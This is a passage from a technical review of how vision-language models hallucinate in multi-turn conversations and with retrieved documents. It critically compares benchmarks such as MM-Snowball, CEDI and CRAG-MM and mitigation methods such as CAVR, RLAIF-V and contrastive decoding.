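| 4: pronoun | 0.60 | 8.60 | 13.85 | 51.85 | 63.95 | 59.45 |
| 5: inference | 0.50 | 3.15 | 5.05 | 49.35 | 62.55 | 65.15 |
| 6: told to look again | 33.10 | 46.90 | 72.05 | 77.80 | 78.25 | 76.35 |
| Turns 3 to 5 all correct | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 23.25 | 41.70 | 36.95 |

LLaVA almost always accepted the false premise. The two Qwen models often rejected it at turn 3 but did so far less often by turn 5. GPT-5, Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 did much better, although even Seed-1.6 completed turns 3 to 5 without an error in fewer than half of the dialogues. The other eight models did so in less than 5%.

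Accuracy on the opening question poorly predicted this resistance. GLM-4.6V, a model with 106 billion parameters, had the highest turn 1 accuracy of the eleven models, 68.25%, but fell to 10.35% at turn 5. Kimi K2.5 started about three points lower, and its accuracy did not fall.

The type of question also changes from turn to turn, which makes the curve harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop at turn 2 to interference from the conversation, but that turn asks about fine details, which are harder anyway, and every model did worse there, including the three that later resisted best. To check whether the timing of the false premise mattered, they removed turn 1 or turn 2 at random, and the same pattern appeared one turn earlier. They would also need each model's accuracy on the same question with a truthful history or no history to separate the effect of the conversation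 from the difficulty of the question.

The benchmark includes a correct and a false scripted answer for every turn, but neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the tested models saw these scripts or their own replies as the earlier answers in the conversation. The results fit false scripts somewhat better. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 51.45% of turn 3 questions correctly but only 13.85% at turn 4, so in at least 37.6% of the dialogues it went wrong immediately after rejecting the premise. That would be surprising if its own rejection were still in the conversation, though a confusing question at turn 4 could have the same effect. If the models saw false scripts, the drop measures how readily a model goes along with someone else's error, not how its own errors grow.

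The recovery at turn 6 suggests that the false history had kept the model from using the image but had not destroyed the information. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with 800 pairs of similar images that have different correct answers. The researchers let a model reason about one image, swapped in the other, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own reasoning. The model usually continued as if the image had not changed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 88.8% when it saw only the new image and 34.1% after the swap. When the instruction to check came from the user in a new turn, accuracy returned to 85.4%.

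Shi and colleagues found that the user's instruction raised the model's attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. When they doubled the attention weights on the image without any user instruction, the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is stronger evidence than the attention measurements in the studies of maths training, because the researchers changed the attention and the answers improved. It also suggests that asking the model to look again can help when a user suspects an error. Reasoning versions were more vulnerable than ordinary ones in every direct comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points after the swap with reasoning training and 17.9 without it.

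### Mitigations on the six-turn test

Jiang and colleagues tested seven mitigations on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VCD contrasts the image with a noisy copy (see the section on decoding). OPERA penalises over-reliance on a few summarising tokens, while DoLA and DeCo draw on predictions from the model's earlier layers. MemVR feeds the visual tokens in again when the model is uncertain. Only RVD and the paper's own method, CAVR, were designed for conversations.

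CAVR stands for conflict-aware visual rectification and has two parts. One resembles MemVR and adds visual information to the model's internal state when its next-word prediction is very uncertain. The other resembles RVD and mixes two sets of scores for the next token:

final score = (1 − α) × z(with history) + α × z(without history)

Both runs include the image and the current question. The method sets α by comparing the history-free prediction with one that also lacks the image. The more the image changes the prediction, the higher α is, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat" with the history, and 1 and 5 without it. With α at 0.5, "dog" gets 3 and "cat" gets 4.5, so the model switches from "dog" to the correct answer, "cat".

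These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent:

| Method | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turns 3 to 5 all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.75 | 8.60 | 3.15 | 46.90 | 0.15 |
| VCD | 32.70 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 47.00 | 0.10 |
| OPERA | 32.95 | 8.10 | 2.90 | 46.95 | 0.15 |
| DoLA | 32.45 | 7.95 | 2.85 | 47.25 | 0.10 |
| DeCo | 33.00 | 8.90 | 3.10 | 47.50 | 0.15 |
| MemVR | 32.70 | 8.60 | 3.20 | 47.65 | 0.15 |
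| RVD | 32.80 | 8.95 | 3.30 | 47.20 | 0.20 |
| CAVR | 33.05 | 9.15 | 3.50 | 47.85 | 0.30 |

Jiang and colleagues write that CAVR significantly flattens the decline, but these numbers don't support that claim. At turn 5, CAVR raised the number of correct answers from 63 to 70 out of 2,000, a relative reduction in errors of about 0.4%. The number of dialogues without an error in turns 3 to 5 rose from 3 to 6. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, so it is hard to tell whether such small differences are more than chance, and grading errors could easily be larger than these differences.

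LLaVA's results are even less informative, because it answered correctly in only 34 of the 2,000 dialogues at turn 3 and 10 at turn 5. A method could make such a model noticeably more faithful to the image and still leave nearly every answer wrong. CAVR raised the turn 5 figure to 13. Its largest gain was at turn 6, from 33.10% to 35.25% accuracy, but DeCo, which wasn't designed for conversations, reached 35.15%.

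A lack of room for improvement can't explain everything, however. Qwen was right about a third of the time at turn 3 and almost half the time at turn 6, and no method raised its accuracy by more than 0.3 points at turn 3 or one point at turn 6.

The design of the questions probably explains part of why RVD and CAVR fail. Both use a run without the conversation history to counter false details in it, but at turns 3 and 5 the current question also contains the false detail. If the user asks why the dog is lying down, the question still mentions the dog after the earlier conversation is removed. At turn 4, the question refers to "it", which is unclear without the history. CAVR's other part activates only when the model is uncertain, and a model that has accepted the false premise may be quite confident.

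### Finding the false answers with a second model

RVD works much better when the false statement is in an earlier answer and the new question is neutral. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs*. They used the 4,973 questions in Zhong and colleagues' MMHalSnowball and 5,000 five-turn dialogues from *VisDiaHalBench* (2024), and asked each final question with no history, with a truthful history and with a false one. This is a cleaner comparison than MM-Snowball's because only the history changes.

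Their own method tries to identify which earlier answers are false before the model relies on them. A separate image-question model, BLIP, scores each earlier answer and a set of alternatives of the same type. If the conversation has described the sofa as red, for example, the alternatives are other colours. The support for the answer is:

support = average of σ(score of the answer − score of an alternative)

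The function σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie. If the average is 0.5 or lower, the method treats the answer as doubtful. It then runs the model with attention to the doubtful words, relative to the rest of the text, cut to about 2% of its normal value. Another run uses the earlier questions without their answers, and a view of the most relevant part of the image. The final scores combine these two runs and add a contrast with the ordinary run. This contrast favours words that became more likely when the model attended less to the doubtful answers.

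Averaging can let through a false answer that is close to the true one. If the sofa is red and an earlier answer called it orange, BLIP may score orange below red but above every other colour. The average could then be well above 0.5, and the false answer would pass. This can't happen with a yes/no question, which has only one alternative. The method also skips answers for which it has no suitable set of alternatives.

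The table gives the accuracy on the final question, in percent.

| Test and model | Decoding | No history | Truthful history | False history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalSnowball, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 71.00 | 88.74 | 14.72 |
| | VCD | 70.02 | 88.84 | 17.60 |
| | RVD | 71.00 | 83.87 | 32.62 |
| | Triadic | 77.30 | 91.17 | 48.34 |
| VisDiaHalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 77.16 | 86.38 | 30.72 |
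| | VCD | 77.60 | 86.80 | 32.04 |
| | RVD | 77.16 | 87.20 | 43.36 |
| | Triadic | 83.06 | 91.28 | 83.04 |
| VisDiaHalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 80.86 | 88.44 | 54.62 |
| | RVD | 80.86 | 82.04 | 76.90 |
| | Triadic | 81.52 | 87.10 | 80.66 |

RVD more than doubled LLaVA's accuracy on MMHalSnowball when the conversation history was false, but on MM-Snowball it left the same model's accuracy at turn 5 unchanged at 0.50%. So a gain may fail to transfer even between two conversation tests. When the history was truthful, RVD lowered accuracy in two of the three comparisons, because it discounts the whole conversation, including the parts that help.

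The other baselines were M3ID, PAI, SID, AvisC and CAI, all designed for single questions. On VisDiaHalBench, M3ID raised LLaVA's accuracy by about two points without a history and by 0.02 points with a false one. AvisC, the contrastive method that had shown a real improvement on yes/no questions, also gained two points without a history, but with a false history it lowered accuracy from 30.72% to 21.24%. On MMHalSnowball, AvisC helped in both conditions. In these direct tests of transfer, the result depends heavily on how the conversation introduces the error.

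The gains from triadic decoding are large enough to hold despite the earlier objection to sampling baselines. When Li and colleagues removed the plausibility constraint from their method, accuracy with a false history on MMHalSnowball rose slightly, to 49.24%. Without BLIP's support scores, accuracy fell to 24.33%, so most of the improvement depends on finding the doubtful answers. Deleting those answers from the conversation trailed the full method by only 1.63 points on MMHalSnowball, but by 12.70 points on VisDiaHalBench, where the histories are longer and contain more useful detail.

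Li and colleagues did not test their method on MM-Snowball or compare it with CAVR. The method checks earlier answers but not the user's questions, so it might do little when a question contains the false detail. Both of their tests end in one short answer that a program can match to a key, so they measure whether a false history changes that answer, not how many false claims appear in a longer reply.

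### How much harsher planted errors are

A planted error can be one the model would never make on its own, and these tests include one in every conversation. The results may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, measured the difference using conversations in which the user gives only true information.

In one study, 18 models received frames from a video and an incomplete question, such as which object the user was thinking of. They then received two to seven true clues that together identified the answer, for example that the object collides with something blue. Average accuracy was 50.0% when the clues came in one list and 39.3% when they came one per turn, with the model replying each time. Every model did worse with one clue per turn, with losses ranging from 3.9 points for OpenAI's o3 to 20.6 for InternVL3.5-8B.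 The video stayed in the input throughout, so the models could have checked their early guesses against it.

On a smaller set of 3,218 questions, Suresh and colleagues edited the conversations before the model gave its final answer. They deleted the model's earlier replies in one version and planted a wrong guess in another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Own replies kept | Own replies deleted | Wrong answer planted |
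|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 46.0 |

Deleting Qwen3-VL-8B's own replies raised its score by 6.2 points, while planting a wrong answer lowered it by 28.9. Planted errors therefore hurt the open models much more than their own replies do, but a planted answer lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 2.2 points. A model's own replies still do some damage, since all six models improved without them.

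Part of the difference arises because a planted error affects every conversation, whereas a model's own replies are sometimes right. When Suresh and colleagues planted the correct answer instead, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose to 92.7%, so the model tends to follow whatever answer the conversation contains. The expected harm in ordinary use depends on how often early errors occur and how strongly the model follows them, and tests with planted errors measure only the second. Even the conversations with true clues may overstate the problem, because they invite the model to guess before it has enough information.

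Suresh and colleagues also found that a model's own replies reduce its reliance on what it sees. They greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence or an equal number of other frames. Hiding the evidence did far less harm in the turn-by-turn conversations than when all the clues came at once. After they deleted the model's earlier replies, hiding the evidence did more harm again in all seven models. This supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation for their results with evidence that doesn't depend on planted errors or attention weights.

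Leaving out a model's earlier replies is easy, and a version that kept the remaining text in its original positions raised scores by 2.2 to 12.6 points on five open models. The method suits this test because all the useful information comes from the user. In many real conversations, however, the user refers back to something the model wrote, such as the second of three suggestions, and that text would be missing from the model's input.

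## Conversations led by a simulated user

In CEDI, the simulated-user test described in the opening section, the model writes all its own replies, so any earlier error it builds on is its own. Li and colleagues also used CEDI to compare four published mitigations with their base models, and this comparison is an unusually direct test of transfer. Only one of the four, RLAIF-V, consistently reduced hallucination in conversation. RLAIF-V trains on free-form answers, which may be why it worked, but so does one of the other three methods.

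### How the simulated user chooses questions

The examiner, which plays the user, is normally GPT-4o. It works from a scene graph of each image's objects, attributes and relations. The grader later compares the tested model's replies with the same graph. People annotated the scene graphs for 100 images, and a program built them for another 500 images from three collections.

The examiner generates a situation and a goal that suit the image, then selects the objects relevant to that goal. At each turn, it either picks one of these objects at random or stays with the previous one, and generates one of four types of question.

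Suppose a photograph shows a street with a no-parking sign but no parking meter, and the user is a driver looking for somewhere to stop. For a regular question, the user asks what hours the sign gives. For a follow-up, the user asks the model to check or expand on its reply. For an adversarial question, the user asks whether there is a parking meter beside the sign, because the two often appear together. For an unanswerable question, the user asks how much the meter charges per hour. The model can answer the adversarial question with a plain "no", but it has to reject the premise of the unanswerable one because there is no meter.

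People who compared conversations about 50 images ranked CEDI's as closer to real use than a caption request or a set of POPE-style questions, but only the difference from POPE was statistically significant. Both alternatives are easy to beat on realism, so a comparison with real conversations, such as those in VisionArena, would be a better check on the simulated user.

### More errors than in captions and yes/no questions

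Crowdworkers marked every phrase in the models' replies that conflicted with the image. The table shows the percentage of sentences with a hallucination. In the improvised conversations, a language model played the user after seeing a few example conversations and did not follow CEDI's step-by-step procedure.

| Model | Captions | Improvised conversations | CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15.0% | 6.4% | 26.6% |
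| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.3% | 16.6% | 38.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with OPERA | 44.7% | 40.6% | 48.9% |

Both kinds of conversation had several turns, but only CEDI's had a higher error rate than captions. So a long conversation doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, and much depends on what the user asks. Automatic grading also showed more hallucination with CEDI on all six models in a larger comparison. By one measure, the rate was 5 to 23 percentage points higher than in captions or improvised conversations. When Li and colleagues removed the invented goal, hallucination scores fell on every model tested, so the goal contributes to the higher rate.

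They also compared conversation with yes/no questions about the same content. A language model turned the claims in each transcript into yes/no questions and kept those answerable from the annotations. The tested model then answered each question on its own.

| Model | Separate yes/no questions | Same content in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.65% | 58.49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.90% | 58.36% |
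| GPT-4o | 67.89% | 67.38% |

Qwen made about a quarter more errors in conversation than on separate yes/no questions, while GPT-4o did almost equally well on both. Judged by the yes/no questions alone, Qwen would therefore look almost as reliable as GPT-4o, although it was nine points less accurate in conversation.

The model's own earlier replies account for some of the difference between conversation and single questions. Five models responded to the conversations with and without the earlier turns in their input. Without them, about 21–25% of the objects mentioned at each turn after the opening turns were not in the annotations. With them, the rate started near 26%, rose to 30–32% within the first third of the conversation and then stayed at about 30%. The models also covered less of the image when they had the earlier turns, because they tended to repeat and elaborate on their previous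 replies. This fits the idea of snowballing, but the rate did not keep rising throughout the conversation as it might in theory.

### Questions that a model should decline

Li and colleagues repeated the test with only regular and follow-up questions, because the adversarial and unanswerable ones are designed to trick the models. The table averages results for Gemma-3-12B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and higher numbers mean more hallucination.

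| Measure | Captions | CEDI without trick questions | Full CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent objects, CHAIR | 29.1% | 45.2% | 48.6% |
| Absent objects, VALOR | 9.8% | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| Severity rated by a language model, MMHal | 30.0% | 34.0% | 39.4% |
| Distance from the annotated scene graph | 88.3 | 156.7 | 160.1 |

Without the trick questions, most of the increase over captions remained on three of the four measures, and the VALOR rate was slightly higher, but on MMHal more than half of the increase disappeared. CHAIR and VALOR give very different rates for the same conversations, so the comparisons within each row are more useful than the absolute rates. The scene-graph distance, which also counts omissions, is the hardest to interpret because a longer transcript has more room for invented details.

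Unanswerable questions still produced the highest error rate per turn. In the human annotations, 62% of errors involved objects that did not exist, and these errors were especially common after adversarial and unanswerable questions. When the user asked what colour the cat on the desk was, LLaVA-1.5 said it was black, although there was no cat.

Another 20% of errors were wrong attributes, often because a model changed a correct answer when the user questioned it. In one conversation, the user suggested that a sign banned parking from 7 am to 7 pm and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to double-check. The model agreed, although the sign gave the hours as 8 am to 2 pm. A user who asks for confirmation this way may get agreement without the model rechecking the image.

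### Four mitigations in conversation

Li and colleagues compared each mitigation with its base model on 200 images. The next table lists their results beside those from earlier tests, which measured how often a detailed description mentioned an absent object. The earlier figures for OPERA and RLAIF-V come from *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), those for REVERSE from *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), and those for SENTINEL from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

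| Method | Base model in CEDI | Descriptions with an absent object, earlier tests | Hallucination in CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% → 45.1% | Similar or higher |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | Consistently lower |
| REVERSE | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.8% → 39.4% | Similar or higher |
| SENTINEL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.7% → 4.3% (on LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Similar or higher |

They conclude that gains on single-turn benchmarks mostly don't carry over to conversation. The results support this for these methods, but all the base models are small. The examiner also adapts its questions to each model's replies, so a mitigated model and its base model didn't get exactly the same questions, which may account for some of the difference between them.

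OPERA may have had little benefit to carry over. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed that hallucinations often begin soon after a token, such as a full stop, that strongly influences all the tokens after it. They suggest that such tokens summarize the earlier text and draw attention away from the image. OPERA uses beam search, which develops several versions of an answer at once and keeps the most probable. It lowers the score of versions in which one token has this strong influence, and if the pattern persists, it goes back and tries a different word.

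In the OPERA paper's tests on LLaVA-1.5, 44.6% of long captions generated with OPERA mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 45.0% for greedy decoding. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell more clearly, from 14.7% to 12.8%. On POPE, the F1 score rose from 82.2 with greedy decoding to 85.4 with OPERA, but ordinary beam search reached 84.9. OPERA did better in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the size of its benefit depends on the set-up.

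Its design also suits long answers better than conversations. OPERA looks for the pattern only among the tokens of the current answer and ignores the prompt, which in a conversation includes the earlier replies. It therefore can't detect when the model relies too heavily on one of those replies. Short replies also contain few tokens in which the pattern can develop, which is how Huang and colleagues explain the small gain on POPE. OPERA had almost no effect on the planted errors in MM-Snowball.

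Annotators found a hallucination in 81.0% of LLaVA's captions and 98.0% of OPERA's. OPERA therefore seems to have made LLaVA much worse, but the two figures may not be comparable. Other parts of the human study used 50 images, and 81.0% isn't possible with 50 captions because each one counts for 2%. LLaVA's captions may therefore come from a different set of images.

The caption results are also surprising because the two earlier studies found fewer errors with OPERA. Here, OPERA's captions were about as long as LLaVA's, but more than twice as many of their sentences contained a hallucination. Different images or stricter annotators could explain the discrepancy. In CEDI's conversations, the OPERA version made fewer errors per conversation (8.5 compared with 9.6), but its replies were about a quarter shorter, so it made more errors per sentence. The annotations provide no evidence that OPERA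 helps in conversation and only weak evidence that it does harm.

REVERSE's failure is more surprising, because it had improved answers to the kind of trick question used in CEDI. Wu and colleagues trained models to mark each important phrase as confident or unconfident, using markers hidden from the user. When the probability of the unconfident marker gets too high, the system goes back to the last confident phrase and tries again. If repeated attempts fail, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence.

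HaloQuest is a set of single questions, including some with false premises and some that the image can't answer. REVERSE raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on this set from 25.4% to 42.9% for false premises and from 26.4% to 55.5% for questions with too little information. Accuracy fell from 51.6% to 41.8% on questions that were answerable but visually difficult, so the model had also become more reluctant to answer questions it could have got right.

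The way the method handles unanswerable questions could explain why the gain did not appear in CEDI. REVERSE often gave an empty answer to these questions, and the system then prompted it again with an instruction to point out the false premise or missing information. Without that second prompt, an empty answer would not correct the user.

The choice of base model could also matter. Because Qwen's original training data is not public, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on 100,000 other examples and used a similarly fine-tuned model without REVERSE as their baseline. If CEDI's base model was the original Qwen release, its comparison also includes any harm from the fine-tuning. REVERSE could then reduce hallucination relative to the fine-tuned baseline without improving on the original model.

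### Why RLAIF-V may have carried over

RLAIF-V first has the model write several answers to the same question about an image. A language model splits each answer into factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions. The system turns each claim into a yes/no question, and a second vision-language model answers it. For LLaVA-1.5, this second model was the larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B.

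An answer's score is minus the number of claims that the second model rejects. If it rejects one claim in the first answer and three in the second, the scores are −1 and −3, and the first answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair. Counting errors could favour short answers that make few claims, so Yu and colleagues removed pairs with very short preferred answers until the average difference in length was under one word. They repeated the process four times, each time with new answers from the latest version of the model.

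People agreed with 96.7% of the preferences produced by splitting answers into claims, but with only 66.7% of those produced when the second model gave each answer one overall rating. After training on the claim-based preferences, 20.6% of the model's descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 53.1% after training on the overall ratings.

The method therefore uses yes/no questions to judge the answers, but the model learns from the complete answers. This could explain why it helps in conversation, where a model also has to decide which claims to include. The benchmark results fit this explanation, since RLAIF-V reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object by 81% in relative terms, but errors on AMBER's yes/no questions by only about 12%. A test with only yes/no questions would have missed most of the benefit.

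SENTINEL is the main evidence against this explanation, because it also trains on preferences between pieces of free text. The model proposes several next sentences for an image description, and two object detectors check each one for objects that aren't in the image. SENTINEL then trains the model to prefer the sentences without absent objects over those with them. In Peng and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, 4.3% of SENTINEL's descriptions mentioned an absent object, compared with 7.8% for RLAIF-V. So free-text training can work well on descriptions and still bring no consistent benefit in conversation, at least on a different base model.

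REVERSE also counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which training on questions and answers guarantees a benefit in conversation. Its full training set contains 6.8 million question-and-answer turns, and its Qwen version was trained on a subset of them.

SENTINEL and RLAIF-V differ in several ways that might matter. SENTINEL learned only from image descriptions and checked only whether objects were present. RLAIF-V also learned from questions that required general knowledge or reading text in the image, and it checked any factual claim, including colours and relations. This broader coverage is closer to the range of questions in CEDI.

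SENTINEL's training text also differs from a real conversation. Each pair of sentences follows a description without any detected hallucinations, so the model isn't trained to recover from its own errors. When Peng and colleagues tested this approach on AMBER, 14.6% of descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 18.6% after training with hallucinations in the preceding text. But this approach may not be the best training for conversation, where a model often has to continue after an earlier error.

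The base model is another possible explanation. RLAIF-V ran on LLaVA-1.5, while SENTINEL and REVERSE ran on the newer Qwen2.5-VL. In the tests by Kong and colleagues described earlier, RLAIF-V had little effect on four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL. It may mainly remove errors that are common in LLaVA-1.5 but less common in newer models. In that case, its success in CEDI would be weak evidence that the same training would help a current assistant.

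Peng and colleagues report that RLAIF-V also made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate on some short tasks. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 35.4% on HallusionBench, which tests reasoning about images and visual illusions, and from 78.5% to 75.2% on general questions about photographs. SENTINEL slightly improved the first score and left the second almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that RLAIF-V brought a small improvement on a different general benchmark, so the losses don't extend to every short task. But someone choosing between the two methods from Peng and colleagues' results would probably pick SENTINEL, and couldn't tell from those results that RLAIF-V is the one that helps in CEDI's conversations.

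The studies that introduced RLAIF-V and SENTINEL, two other preference-training methods, did not test multi-turn conversations. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which compares several newer forms of preference training, also relies on benchmarks for hallucination detection and visual reasoning. Testing Qwen2.5-VL trained with RLAIF-V and LLaVA-1.5 trained with SENTINEL in the same simulated conversations would separate the effect of the training method from that of the base model.

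## Retrieval, web search and deployed assistants

An assistant with web search or a document library receives retrieved documents as well as the conversation. These documents can supply facts that are in neither the image nor the model, but the model can misread them.

In a test of long, cited answers, search lowered the average hallucination rate by 29% for one leading model and by 50% for another, though both still made many unsupported claims. There is much less evidence on whether mitigations designed for images still help when the input includes documents, and the way some of them work suggests they could do harm.

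### From a photograph to a cited answer

*Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower and asks when it was built. To answer from documents, the system first needs a query, which can be the photograph, a written question or both. A search program scores the documents in a library for relevance to the query. The system then puts the best few into the model's input, and the model reads them, writes an answer and, in many products, cites its sources.

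| Step | Example of an error | Could an image mitigation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | The model names a similar tower in another city | Yes, if it improves recognition of particular things |
| Finding documents | The library has no article on the tower | No |
| Choosing passages | An article on the wrong tower ranks first | Only if the model checks the articles against the photograph |
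| Reading | The model gives the year of a renovation | Possibly, but it could also do harm |
| Citing | The link leads to a page that doesn't give the year | Probably not, unless the training covered citations |

The gains in the earlier sections mostly concern common objects. A model with a better POPE score may more reliably tell whether a photograph contains a tower, but the search query depends on which tower it is. Grounding training might be more useful, because a system that searches with a close-up of an object has to crop the right part of the photograph, and a model that draws better bounding boxes could do that more reliably.

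In some systems, the vision-language model does not do the search. For InfoSeek, a set of questions that require detailed knowledge about what an image shows, Kim, Ko and colleagues used a separate model, CLIP, to match images with Wikipedia articles. A hallucination mitigation applied to the vision-language model could then affect only how that model reads the articles and writes the answer.

One of their experiments separates finding the right article from reading it. BLIP-2, an older open model, had an accuracy of 7.9% on InfoSeek without documents and 19.3% with the article that CLIP ranked first. When the researchers always supplied the correct article, accuracy rose to 36.3%. Better search could therefore nearly double this model's accuracy, but the model would still get most questions wrong. When the researchers added four other articles after the correct one, accuracy fell to 22.1%,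 so the model also had trouble ignoring irrelevant text.

These results come from searching an unusually easy library of about 1,700 entries, all relevant to some question in the benchmark. The correct article was harder to find in libraries expanded to 100,000 and 2 million entries with irrelevant articles. A web search has to deal with far more irrelevant pages.

### Why image mitigations might weaken retrieved text

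Several of the mitigations described so far make the model rely more on the image and less on text. This makes sense if the text is the model's own earlier output, which may contain errors. But retrieved documents also enter the model as text, so the same methods might make the model rely less on them. This is an inference from how the methods work and needs to be confirmed by experiment.

The risk is clearest in contrastive decoding. VCD contrasts a run on the clean image with a run on a noisy one, and any retrieved document is in the input for both. *MAD* (2026) explains that a stronger contrast more heavily penalises tokens that don't depend on the image. Tokens that state a fact from a document often don't depend on the image.

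Suppose a user photographs a former church and asks what the building is used for today. According to the retrieved article, it is now a library. The scores below are invented, and the contrast strength α is 1.

| Next word | Original image | Noisy image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| library (from the article) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| church (from the building's appearance) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

If these are the only two options, the model initially gives "library" a probability of 62%. The noise doesn't affect the article, so the score of "library" stays the same, while the score of "church" rises because it depends on the image. After the contrast, "church" leads with 73%. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because "church" was already a likely word. If the system had retrieved an article about the wrong building, the same shift towards the image could have corrected an error.

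The closest evidence comes from conversations, where RVD, which discounts the conversation history, sometimes lowered accuracy when that history was truthful. An accurate document is like a truthful history because the model does better if it uses the text. CAVR also has a run without the dialogue history, and that run would lose any document stored there. OPERA acts only on the current answer, so it probably wouldn't directly reduce a document's influence.

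### Contrastive decoding in favour of documents

Kim, Ko and colleagues used contrastive decoding to strengthen the influence of documents. The simpler of their two methods compares a run that includes the top-ranked document with a run that doesn't:

new score = 2 × z(with document) − z(without document)

Both runs include the image. In the example of the former church, suppose "library" scores 2.0 and "church" 5.5 without the article. With it, they score 5.0 and 4.5, as before. The new scores are 8.0 for "library" and 3.5 for "church", so the contrast now favours the word that the article supports.

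The full method, RMCD, runs the model separately with each of five documents and once with none, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. On InfoSeek, the most relevant document gets a weight of 4. A document with half that relevance gets 1.5, and one with a tenth gets −0.5, which lowers the score of whatever that document supports. The run without documents always gets −1.

The table shows percent accuracy for two of the models tested. The second benchmark, Encyclopedic-VQA, also tests detailed knowledge, and the figures are for questions that need only one step.

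| Model and test | No document | Top document | Simple contrast | Five documents in one input | RMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B, InfoSeek | 13.3 | 20.7 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 19.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, InfoSeek | 7.7 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 13.6 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 22.6 | 27.0 |

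Most of the improvement comes from the documents themselves. With InternVL2.5, the stronger model, RMCD scored only 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than putting all five documents into one input. It helped LLaVA more, because LLaVA did worse with five documents in one input than with a single document. On InfoSeek, the simple contrast did slightly better than RMCD with LLaVA, although Kim, Ko and colleagues describe RMCD as consistently the best method.

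The subtraction also seems to matter less than the weighting. Removing all runs with negative weights lowered BLIP-2's accuracy by only 0.2 points on InfoSeek and 0.7 on Encyclopedic-VQA. This resembles the earlier results for VCD and similar methods, where the contrast itself often contributed little.

The study shows that a decoding method designed for documents can help a model use them. It doesn't test whether VCD or any other mitigation designed for images transfers to this setting, which would require comparing a model with and without the mitigation on the same documents. All the answers are also short, and an invented date lowers accuracy as much as "I don't know" does.

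### Benchmarks that combine images and search

*CRAG-MM* (2025), from Meta, is closer to everyday use because it combines images, search and conversation. It has about 6,500 single questions with images and 2,000 conversations, covering 13 subject areas. Most of the images imitate those captured by wearable devices such as smart glasses. Systems can use the image to search web pages and a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them).

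Straightforward retrieval systems scored only 32% for truthfulness on single questions and 43% in conversations. The best industry systems scored about the same, at 32% and 45%. The conversations and single questions are separate sets and may differ in difficulty, so the higher scores in conversation don't show that earlier turns made the models more truthful.

*CRAG-MM* was also used in the KDD Cup 2025 competition, which had about 1,000 participants. The winning systems improved on the baseline by 28%. This shows that changes to a system can help in a realistic setting, but it doesn't show which changes helped, because better image recognition, better search and more careful answers could all raise the score. Testing a model before and after a single mitigation, with the same search system, would isolate the mitigation's effect.

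Google's FACTS benchmark scores each model separately on different sources of knowledge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes four parts. In one, the model answers factual questions from memory, and in another it has a search tool. A third tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, and the last contains questions about images that also require knowledge of the world.

These separate scores could reveal a mitigation that improves answers about images but makes the model less faithful to documents. However, the leaderboard compares models that differ in size, training data and much else. The four parts also use different tasks, so the gap between a model's search and memory scores doesn't measure how much search helped.

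Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model leads the ranking. It also credits the researchers with keeping some questions private, which makes it harder for companies to train for the test.

### How much search helps in long answers

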